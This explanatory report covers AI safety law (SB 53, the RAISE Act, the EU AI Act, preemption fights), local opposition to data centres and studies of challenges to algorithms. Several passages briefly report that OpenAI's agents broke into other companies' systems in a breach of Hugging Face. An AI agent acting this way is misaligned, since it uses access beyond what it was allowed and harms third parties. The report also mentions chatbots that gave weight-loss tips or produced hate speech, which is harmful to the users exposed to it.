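- raised the revenue at which the strictest duties begin from $100 million to $500 million a year;
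- removed the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer;
- let companies keep risk assessments of models they use only internally from the public, though the state gets confidential summaries.

The state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups acknowledged the improvements but still opposed the bill. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error. Their lobbying may explain some of the amendments, but Newsom's earlier veto also gave Wiener a reason to ask for less. In addition, an expert group Newsom had convened favoured transparency over technical mandates.

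Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that many developers already followed. This made the bill easy for developers to accept, but it also suggests that the bill would change little at first. OpenAI had wanted California to accept compliance with the EU's code of practice, or an agreement with a federal agency, in place of compliance with the state's own rules. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and testing, according to *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53* (Goryachev, 2026).

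The late amendments widened a gap in the reporting rules that the breach exposed. One limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and the final law covers loss of control only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems without physically hurting anyone, so the company may not have had to report the breach. Outsiders may learn little even about reported incidents, because the California Legislature exempted the reports from public-records requests and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027.

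### The complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project, a small non-profit watchdog that had supported SB 53, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published a framework that promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and place it in one of three tiers for each. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

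The main duty at issue is OpenAI's duty to follow its own framework. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and given Astra that policy's highest rating for cyber risk. This answer is reasonable for cyberattacks, because the public got much of the same information under another name. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not assess. OpenAI may have assessed that risk privately, but SB 53 also requires a public report on each model that covers the risk assessments and any thresholds the model reached.

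The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the framework required the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Fortune). A company that writes its own rules can word them in a way that allows this kind of defence.

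Only California's attorney general can seek the penalty. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If each missing tier counted separately, it would be

3 releases × 4 tiers × $1 million = $12 million.

The strictest duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue. The requirement to publish may have more effect than the fine, since it gave the Midas Project something to check.

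California Attorney General Bonta had announced no claim for penalties under SB 53 by early December. His office said in October that it was monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, but the lawsuit he filed in November relies on older, general laws. His department had estimated that an earlier version of SB 53 would require eight more staff and about $2 million a year, which it could not pay for from its existing budget.

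With so few staff, the state needs watchdogs to read the companies' reports, but the watchdogs are small too. Legal discovery can help these challengers, but it can also burden them. Encode had three employees in 2025 when OpenAI demanded documents from it during the lawsuit with Musk. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, received a demand for every message and document he had about OpenAI's governance and investors, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI said it was looking for links to Musk, but critics, including former OpenAI director Helen Toner, called the company's tactics intimidation.

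### Anthropic's policy and the White House accord

SB 53 gives companies a reason to make vague promises in their frameworks, because precise ones give the attorney general more to enforce. The law also lets companies change their frameworks, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. The company had promised to pause development if it could not make its safeguards adequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy also introduced regular risk reports, which give outsiders some additional information.

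Anthropic reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. That could be true, but a rival's progress does not make Anthropic's own model safer. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic had warned that without the law, companies might "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" to compete. Anthropic weakened its own pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and nothing in the law prevented it.

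The federal government has also relied on companies' promises. In May 2026, officials were considering whether to require companies to get government clearance before releasing some frontier models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. President Trump instead signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

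### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act went through similar changes. Like SB 1047, the version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The act still adds to California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who had to start registering in November 2026. A repeat violation can cost up to $3 million.

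Illinois's frontier law adds the outside audits that California abandoned. An auditor with access to internal records could have told the public whether OpenAI assigned the missing tiers. Auditing whether a model is safe is harder. In a critique of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist. Early audits may mostly confirm that a company followed its own procedures.

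### The European Commission's powers

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can:

- demand documents and information from the developer;
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so;
- require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market;
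- fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher.

A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million. The power to restrict a model matters more, because it lets the Commission overrule a release decision, which no official can do under SB 53. During Italy's privacy case, OpenAI moved the case to another country's regulator by opening an office there. A developer could not do that under these rules, because the Commission enforces them centrally.

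The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers so far, though four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice that the industry helped draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

The EU has postponed other parts of the act. Rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law delayed them by 16 months, to December 2027, and moved the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The same law added a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

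### Attempts to override the states

Congress has twice rejected proposals for federal law to displace state AI laws, which is known as preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to a defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

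Trump then issued an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states", according to Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026), in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. He was right that an order does not repeal a statute, but a lawsuit can still put pressure on a state. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges by xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's legislators had already delayed the act once, so they might have weakened it anyway.

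In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed barring states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use them. In return, the largest developers would face independent audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). These federal duties would be stricter than California's, but the main ones would also expire after three years, and states could not fill the gaps in the meantime.

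### The case for one national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily build a separate version for Illinois. The strictest state can therefore set the rules for the whole country, including for people who cannot vote for its legislators. Reporting through several systems also takes up staff time during an emergency, and federal agencies know more than states about weapons and foreign threats. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* quotes Representative Erin Houchin, who backed the June draft, as arguing that the United States should not let "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" put it behind China. Even Anthropic told California that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them.

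Opponents answer that states have acted while Congress has not. State laws also differ less than Houchin suggests, at least on frontier safety, because New York changed its law to resemble California's. A company that reports every serious incident by New York's deadline will usually be ahead of California's.

Supporters of national rules also say officials can focus on a few companies. Obernolte and Trahan filed the safety part of their proposal in July as the FRONTIER Act, and a co-sponsor, Scott Franklin, praised it for covering only "the handful of companies" at the frontier (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Concentration is an advantage here, because a regulator can get to know five companies, place auditors in each and question their executives, but could not do this with five hundred. Large developers can also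 afford expensive safeguards. The head of an AI control company told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors might not be able to afford them.

The trade groups that opposed SB 53 pointed to a weakness in this approach: a smaller developer such as China's DeepSeek can also build a risky model. A government may also come to depend on the companies it supervises. AI businesses in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and the boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a governor deciding whether to sign a strict law has a strong reason to keep these companies in the state.

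### Evidence of industry influence

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, presented at a conference in June 2026, Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to map how this happens in AI. They listed 27 mechanisms, including lobbying, hiring former officials and exaggerating what a technology can do. Two researchers then read each of 100 news articles, marked which mechanisms appeared, and found 249 instances.

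The researchers had collected 25 of the articles themselves because they concerned capture, and drew the other 75 from Reuters coverage around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the first group but only 3 per cent of the second, so the count depends heavily on the choice of articles. Identifying the mechanisms also required a lot of judgement. Before discussing their answers, the two readers had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

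The authors say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes conduct that may have no effect on regulation, such as breaking an existing copyright law. The study is most useful as a guide to tactics and the arguments used with them. The most common argument, found in 16 per cent of the articles, was that "regulation stifles innovation". Showing that a company captured a law would require evidence such as SB 53's successive drafts, along with records of who asked for each change.

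Election spending is easier to count. By September 2026, Leading the Future, a group that favours light federal rules, had raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic (Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026)).

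| Group | Spending on the 2026 midterms | Candidates backed | Elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 48 | 41, with two races not yet called |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Leading the Future's higher success rate means little because it backed many candidates in safe seats. The Intercept found that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

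Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost the June primary. Money alone does not explain his defeat, but the spending against him may still discourage state legislators from sponsoring similar bills. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

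Anthropic's spending in support of stricter rules makes it harder to describe the companies' influence simply as regulatory capture. The company may sincerely want those rules, and it may also gain if they suit its existing practices better than a competitor's. Either way, voters saw a dispute over AI regulation in which people from two of the companies facing regulation financed both sides.

### The new Congress

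Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act without waiting for Obernolte's agreement. Her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Companies would get a national minimum but not the uniformity they asked for. Someone would also have to decide which law is stricter when, for example, a state sets a shorter reporting deadline but does not require audits.

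In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that light rules are the realistic option because Trump can veto whatever Congress passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will have at least 259 and 56, so they could need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

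## Local opposition to data centres

Frontier developers train and run their models in data centres, which are buildings full of servers. In most of the United States, building one requires local permission. A town council can refuse it with a simple majority, while a federal AI law has to get past Congress and the president. In October 2024 residents of Peculiar, Missouri, got their town to refuse a data centre. Opponents elsewhere have stopped some projects but not others, and several developers have sued the places that turned them down.

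### Peculiar, Missouri

Peculiar is a small town about 20 miles south of Kansas City. *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026) reports that a large technology company approached the town's leaders about a site in 2023, and that nobody told residents the company's name. Mayor Doug Stark announced the plan in January 2024. The developer, Diode Ventures, proposed to spend $1.5 billion on up to seven 300,000-square-foot buildings on about 500 acres next to homes and businesses. In *Harper Road Technology Park Updates*, Diode Ventures predicted at least 100 permanent jobs and as many as 1,000 during construction.

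The town of Peculiar added data centres to the uses it allowed on light industrial land. Robert Wells, an alderman on the town's governing board, later said that staff had misled the board by comparing data centres to the manufacture of computer equipment. Pi and colleagues record that non-disclosure agreements prevented officials from sharing details. The company behind the project at first met residents, sometimes in their homes, but when residents kept objecting, it talked mainly to the mayor and the town administrator in private.

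Opponents put up yard signs and formed a Facebook group of nearly 1,000 people, equal to about a sixth of the town's population, though Stark said many opponents lived outside the city limits. A resident of Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, shared her campaign materials with them.

In the summer the aldermen sent the rezoning back to the town's planners, Data Center Dynamics reported. In September the planning commission proposed removing data centres from the zoning code, and on 21 October the aldermen voted unanimously to do so, as Ledonne reported in *Peculiar reverses zoning for data center after cries from neighbors*. Stark blamed a "boisterous and ill-informed group" and said the dispute had made it harder for the town to attract other development.

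Pi and colleagues list the case as "Peculiar v. Diode Ventures", but there is no public sign that Diode sued. It may have had little to sue over, since it said shortly before the vote that it had no active application because the city had extended a moratorium (a temporary halt on such projects). The *Diode Ventures* entry in Baxtel, an industry directory, lists the project as withdrawn.

The residents never got full information, but they got a hearing and a binding decision. The fourth step was unusually easy, because the town only had to leave the land as it was, and a 500-acre building site would be hard to hide. A future board could still put data centres back into the code.

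### Why a local permit helps

National campaigns to slow AI down have achieved much less. Thousands of people signed an open letter in March 2023 asking developers to pause their largest training runs for six months, but no pause followed. In 2025 an activist went on hunger strike for 30 days to demand that Anthropic stop developing more advanced AI, but Pi and colleagues found no report of a response from the company. Unlike Diode, which needed the town's agreement to build, Anthropic could carry on without the activist's agreement.

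The harm from a data centre is also easier to demonstrate than the danger of a future model, because anyone can visit a finished data centre and listen to its cooling units. In *United in Opposition*, LeBeau (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having a data centre built near them. The objectors don't have to agree about AI. In one group in Independence, Missouri, some members worry about the environment, others about national security or jobs.

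The local officials who decide on data centres live among the people who object, and Fortune (2026) describes crowds of angry residents confronting them at once-quiet municipal meetings. Opponents in Peculiar had to persuade only a handful of aldermen, whereas an Ohio campaign to ban data centres above 25 megawatts through the state constitution needed more than 400,000 signatures just to reach the ballot.

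Local officials also have strong reasons to approve data centres. Osawatomie, Kansas, a town of about 4,000 people, collects $3.1 million a year in property tax, and a proposed data centre would eventually pay it nearly $22 million. In Illinois, the Sangamon County Board approved a $500 million data centre in April 2026 after several contentious meetings, according to MPR News' *As people protest data centers across the Heartland, lawmakers rush to regulate* (2026).

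Residents can use this leverage only if they hear about a project in time. The AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*, a campaign document, says 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Sellers raise their prices for a rich buyer, which gives a company a fair reason for secrecy, but only until it has secured the land.

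In published messages about a $6 billion project in Festus, Missouri, an official asked whether the town could annex the land without a public hearing, and added that people driving past at highway speed would have little time to read the sign. Residents sued in April 2026, alleging that officials had met in groups of two or three to avoid the state's open-meetings law (KBIA, *Data center opposition group sues Festus and proposed developer*, 2026). On 10 December, a judge was due to consider whether to decide the case without a trial (Carbery, *Data center summary judgment hearing set*).

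### Moratoria and lawsuits

Peculiar changed its mind before Diode had an application pending. But Urbana, Ohio, turned against a Thor Equities project in early 2026, after it had annexed and rezoned the site and negotiated a tax break. It passed a 12-month moratorium in March, banned data centres in June, and now faces a lawsuit, according to WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026). In US land-use law, a developer that has obtained approvals and spent money relying on them can often claim a right to finish under the old rules. A town therefore faces less legal risk if it objects before granting any approvals.

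The threat of damages can be enough to make a local government drop a moratorium on data centres. In May 2026 Hill County adopted what was apparently the first county moratorium in Texas, and a developer sued for $100 million. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the commissioners withdrew the moratorium two weeks after adopting it and replaced it with a checklist for developers. According to KXXV, the county then paid $100,000 towards the developer's legal fees.

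Saline Township, Michigan, voted four to one to settle with the developer, Related Digital, after the township's lawyers advised that a case against the company would be hard to win. The project is especially relevant to AI companies' power because the campus is for OpenAI and Oracle. It went ahead, but the township got promises to preserve wild areas, restore the land if the data centre goes unused, and invest several million dollars a year in the community, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

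Developers don't always win in court. Two developers lost a suit in Hood County, Texas, in July, KTTZ (2026) reported. In October, however, a Missouri judge stopped Benton County from enforcing its moratorium while a developer's case continues, according to KSMU's *Contentions over data center development prompt suits across the Ozarks* (2026).

Statewide moratoria have been harder to pass. Legislators proposed them in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of adopting the first, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026).

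### Voting officials out

Voters can punish officials more reliably than they can stop construction. In April 2026, Festus voters removed all four council members up for re-election. Voters in Independence have gone further, but the data centre there is still under construction.

The city council of Independence, Missouri, approved more than $6 billion in tax breaks for Nebius, a Dutch company that is building a data centre on 400 acres. KCUR (2026) reported that residents tried to put the incentives to a public vote, but the city said the ordinance had already taken effect, and a judge ruled for the city in March 2026. Nebius broke ground in April. On 1 September, nearly 70 per cent of voters chose to recall a councilman who had supported the incentives. He was the third supporter to lose an election. Palmer reports in *Bly Road residents file 52-page lawsuit to stop Independence AI data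 center* that residents have also sued to halt the work.

A vote on future projects can do more than a vote on officials, if the town allows it. The city of Edgerton, Kansas, sued two residents over their petition for a public vote on a proposed data centre. A judge threw out the suit in September under a state law that protects public participation, and the petition can proceed, according to the Johnson County Post's *Judge dismisses Edgerton’s lawsuit against residents who filed anti-data center petition* (2026).

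### Counting contested projects

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch. It is run by 10a Labs, an AI research and security-testing firm, according to Gizmodo's *75 Data Center Projects Were Disrupted in the First Quarter of 2026*.

| Period | Value of projects "blocked or delayed" | Opposition groups |
|---|---|---|
| The two years before its first report | $64 billion | 142 |
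| 2025 | $156 billion | 396 at the end of the year |
| January to March 2026 | About $130 billion, across at least 75 projects | 833 |

Most of the project value in the first row was delayed rather than blocked. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* counts $18 billion (28 per cent) as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. Readers can easily confuse the two, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 75 data center build-outs worth $130 billion* describes the whole 2026 total in its headline as "successfully blocked". Adding up project values also exaggerates short delays, because a $5 billion project that opens a month late adds as much to the total as one that never opens.

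The free summary does not explain how Data Center Watch decides that opposition caused a delay. The firm sells the project-by-project data, so it benefits when developers and investors think local opposition is a serious risk. The figures may still be right, but outsiders cannot check them without paying.

The summary also gives no number for projects that officials approved despite opposition, so it cannot show how often residents win. LeBeau cites a Pew estimate that about 1,500 US data centres are on the way. Seventy-five projects would be 5 per cent of that total, though the two organisations may count projects differently.

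### Where the computing goes instead

Keeping a data centre out of Peculiar was a victory for the people who would have lived beside it. But Data Center Dynamics noted that Diode, the developer, was already working on at least three other campuses around Kansas City. Although there is no evidence that the unnamed client moved to one of them, a developer with several sites can lose one without giving up its plans.

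Google has also had more than one site to choose from in Missouri. KCUR's *Google linked to secretive Missouri data center that spurred protests* (2025) reports that protests in 2025 stopped a project in St. Charles by a company with links to Google, and that the city imposed a one-year ban on data centres. By September 2026 Google and Amazon were building on a combined 1,900 acres in Montgomery County. A residents' group there has won the right to continue a lawsuit over inadequate public notice, according to Missouri News Network's *Advocacy group can continue to challenge data centers* (2026).

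Companies that face local opposition sometimes move only a short distance. A resident told The New Republic that after people in Memphis objected to unpermitted gas turbines at xAI's data centre, the company set the turbines up again just across the state line in Mississippi. If so, the objectors got the turbines out of their city, but xAI kept a source of power nearby.

States can also overrule towns, because local governments get their zoning powers from the state. Michigan did this for large wind and solar farms in 2023, when it let developers apply to a state regulator if local rules were stricter than the state's. A legislature that wanted data centres could pass a similar law.

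Even a lasting zoning decision controls only how land is used. Peculiar's aldermen could keep seven buildings away from their constituents' homes, but they had no authority over what the client trained, how it tested its models or when it released them. If a town made safety testing a condition of a permit, a court would probably strike down the condition, because zoning conditions normally have to address the development's own effects, such as noise, traffic and water use.

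### Frontier developers and the power supply

Nobody appears to have published a measurement showing that local opposition slowed a frontier developer. Data Center Watch counts construction projects, and the public often doesn't know who would have used them. If a developer plans ten data centres of equal size and one opens a year late, it has 10 per cent less computing power that year than planned, or a smaller shortfall if it can rent some elsewhere. Whether this delays a model depends on which work the company postpones, and companies rarely disclose that.

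Opposition could still have a cumulative effect. If enough towns refuse data centres, developers may have to accept worse sites, pay more to the towns that will take them, or wait longer. The Saline Township settlement is a modest example, since OpenAI's campus went ahead but at a higher price.

Electricity shortages can delay data centres even where nobody opposes them. Utilities and officials in Northern Virginia, Atlanta and South Carolina have worried about whether the grid can meet demand from data centres, according to the Press Herald. A late opening is therefore evidence of successful opposition only if the electricity would have been ready on time.

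Unlike Hill County's moratorium, Texas's August 2026 pause on grid connections does not stop a developer from building, and a company may be able to avoid the wait by generating its own electricity. In Independence, a separate company is building a gas plant to supply the Nebius site.

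## What studies of many challenges found

Residents stopped the data centre in Peculiar but not the one in Independence, and the two places differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by comparing dozens of disputes. Pi and colleagues compared 43, from one over Idaho's disability budgets to the one that led to book authors' settlement with Anthropic.

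### How 87 candidates became 43 cases

The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about AI failures, for words such as "protest", "petition" and "lawsuit". They took more cases from the news and from two earlier studies, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) and *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025). After removing duplicates, they had 87 candidates and kept the 43 that were disputes with a concrete demand and an identifiable target. They stopped adding cases when further ones revealed nothing new. This is a good way to find variety, but it does not produce a representative sample.

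One researcher coded every case and built a timeline for each, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first coder about 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed a source, and they settled these by discussion.

The authors found six ways in which institutions respond to a challenge:

- Denying responsibility. Air Canada told a tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.
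- Denying or playing down the harm. The driverless taxi company Cruise first left out of its account to regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian.
- Restricting who can challenge them, and where. São Paulo's authorities said that Brazil's data protection law did not cover facial recognition in the metro.
- Defending the system as the best choice, as Boris Johnson did with England's exam grades.
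- Keeping the system secret, as Idaho did with its formula.
- Conceding little, or slowly. Amazon appealed against a French fine for monitoring its workers too closely, and continued the monitoring in the meantime.

They sorted outcomes into the individual, system and structural levels, and added a fourth category for challenges that had changed little or were still unresolved. Their appendix lists the challengers and outcomes in each case. The rough count below is based on that list but is not the authors' own. It treats an outcome as substantive if they recorded compensation, a reversed decision, a repaired or withdrawn system, or a change in policy or services.

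| Challenger | Cases | Cases with a substantive outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Affected individuals | 26 | 18 (69%) |
| Public-interest groups | 31 | 21 (68%) |
| Worker and professional groups | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Regulators and oversight bodies | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| All cases | 43 | 30 (70%) |

Workers appear to do best, but one more failure would have lowered their success rate to 71 per cent. Most cases (37 of 43) involved more than one kind of challenger and are counted in more than one row, so the table cannot show who was responsible for a success.

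The total is probably too generous. The appendix records Idaho's formula as abandoned and the Amazon fine as a structural change, although the paper elsewhere cites both as examples of minimal outcomes. It records a children's version of Instagram as abandoned, but Facebook had paused it before the lawsuit. It also lists compensation in a McDonald's wage case that the paper describes as still in progress. Without these four, the total falls to 26 of 43, or 60 per cent.

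### Do strengths make up for weaknesses?

Five factors recurred in the authors' explanations of why challenges succeeded or failed:

- how clearly challengers could trace a harm to someone;
- whether they built a coalition and attracted attention;
- what a change would cost the institution, and whether it had an alternative;
- whether anyone could enforce a decision;
- how challengers framed the problem.

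The paper's boldest claim is that a surplus of one factor cannot make up for a lack of another. Suppose each factor gets a score from 0 to 1. If the scores added up, a challenge with 1 on four factors and 0 on the fifth would have 4 points out of 5 and a good chance of success. If the claim is right, that challenge would probably fail because it lacks the fifth factor.

The best evidence from these studies is the contrast between the European challenges to Clearview AI and the writers' lawsuit against Anthropic. The challengers in both disputes had documented the problem and organised well, but only the writers had a court that could make the company pay.

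San Francisco's ban on facial recognition fits this claim less easily. In 2019 a coalition of 26 organisations persuaded the city's legislators to stop city agencies from using the technology. The campaigners mainly wanted to prevent future harm, so a strong coalition seems to have made up for the lack of an identifiable victim. But the coalition also had a legislature willing to act. European regulators dealing with Clearview could not make up for the lack of such support with publicity. The cases therefore fit a narrower claim better, that attention rarely helps much if nobody can compel the institution to change or impose serious consequences for refusing. The authors did not score the factors, so their data cannot properly test either version.

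### After a formal win

Pi and colleagues also argue that, early on, challengers most need to show who caused the harm, and that enforcement matters most once they have a ruling or a promise of reform.

The authors rely heavily on Idaho here, but San Francisco also supports their conclusion. A 2024 lawsuit alleged that the city's police had evaded the ban by having others run searches for them. That March, voters also weakened the city's oversight by letting the police adopt surveillance tools first and seek approval within a year.

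The claim is partly true by definition, since nobody can enforce a ruling that does not exist yet. It is still useful advice for campaigners, who may spend all their money on winning and have none left for the years that follow. Enforcement is easier when a company needs permission to operate than when a state has to collect a fine from an unwilling company abroad. After the dragging incident, California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled its fleet to update the software.

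### The 2023 pause letter

Three other challenges in the study also succeeded quickly, for the same reasons as the protests over England's exam grades. In December 2020, junior doctors at Stanford's hospital protested against an algorithm that had left front-line staff out of the first COVID-19 vaccinations, and the hospital dropped it within days. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, withdrew its Tessa chatbot in 2023 after it gave people weight-loss tips. Scatter Lab, a Korean start-up, suspended its Lee-Luda chatbot over hate speech but released a new version the next year.

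The authors contrast these with the open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause quickly.

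The letter started a wide debate about regulation but did not lead to a pause. In April, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5, but he also criticised the letter for lacking technical detail. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

Pi and colleagues say the letter failed because the harm it warned of lay in the future, so people could dispute it, and because its demand threatened the industry's commercial plans. The letter had both problems, so its failure doesn't show which mattered more. Other cases in the study help to separate them, although the grouping below is again not the study's own.

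| | The demand left the main business or activity alone | The demand threatened it |
|---|---|---|
| The harm had happened | Tessa chatbot: withdrawn. Exam grades: replaced | Clearview in the EU: fines unpaid. Cruise: permits suspended |
| The harm was anticipated | Project Maven: Google let the contract end. Apple's photo scanning: cancelled | Pause letter: no pause |

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos on people's devices for child sexual abuse images before the photos were uploaded. Privacy groups objected, and Apple paused the plan within a month and later cancelled it. Google and Apple both gave way over harms that had not yet happened, so a challenge over future harms can succeed if the company gives up little by meeting the demand. Demands that threatened a company's main business did badly, except where a regulator controlled the company's permits.

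Seven hand-picked cases prove little, but they suggest that the pause letter failed mainly because its demand was so large and nobody could compel the companies to agree. Competition made agreement even harder. OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

For challenges of this kind, the authors recommend building up evidence and procedural safeguards before demanding that an institution withdraw a system. They suggest coordinated freedom-of-information requests, which could obtain records from São Paulo's metro but not from a private laboratory. Laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers publish their safety frameworks, partly substitute for such requests.

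### Why institutions abandon algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led an institution to abandon the algorithm. They divide a typical campaign into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. Campaigns can skip phases or go back to earlier ones. "Death" covers what happens after an institution drops a system, including whether it compensates anyone. Most of the institutions that dropped a system did not.

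Most of the abandoned systems ended because their owners chose to stop using them. Oregon's human services department halted a tool for predicting child maltreatment two weeks after a critical Associated Press article, although the pilot had run for four years. When courts or government agencies forced owners to stop, the process took much longer and cost far more. Idaho's plaintiffs needed 2,000 hours of lawyers' time and more than $40,000 of expert advice to reach a settlement.

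Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products were also easier to withdraw than those that other systems depended on. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a developer to withdraw a frontier model, because many other companies may have built products on it.

The total of 24 includes some partial victories. Johnson and colleagues counted a system as abandoned if at least one user had dropped it. They therefore included PredPol, which predicts where crimes will occur, although its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other police departments.

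"By choice" also covers many possible motives. Few owners explained their decisions, and Johnson and colleagues suspected that shareholders or poor financial forecasts had influenced some of them. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) argues that the earlier study explains how organisations abandon systems but not why. Its list of reasons includes ethical concerns, outside objections and the law, but also technical failure, lack of money and changes in a company's priorities.

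Chappidi and Singh found 91 abandoned systems in a database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies. Of these systems, 77 were already in use when their owners dropped them. News reports seldom cover projects abandoned before that stage, so Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who work on AI. They asked about abandoned projects and about projects that an organisation had continued but respondents thought it should have stopped. A study based on public campaigns would miss most projects of both kinds.

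### When companies respond to harm

Richards and colleagues studied who responds publicly after an AI system causes harm. They examined 962 incidents from a database whose editors had marked 48 of them as having a response. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to make a response more likely.

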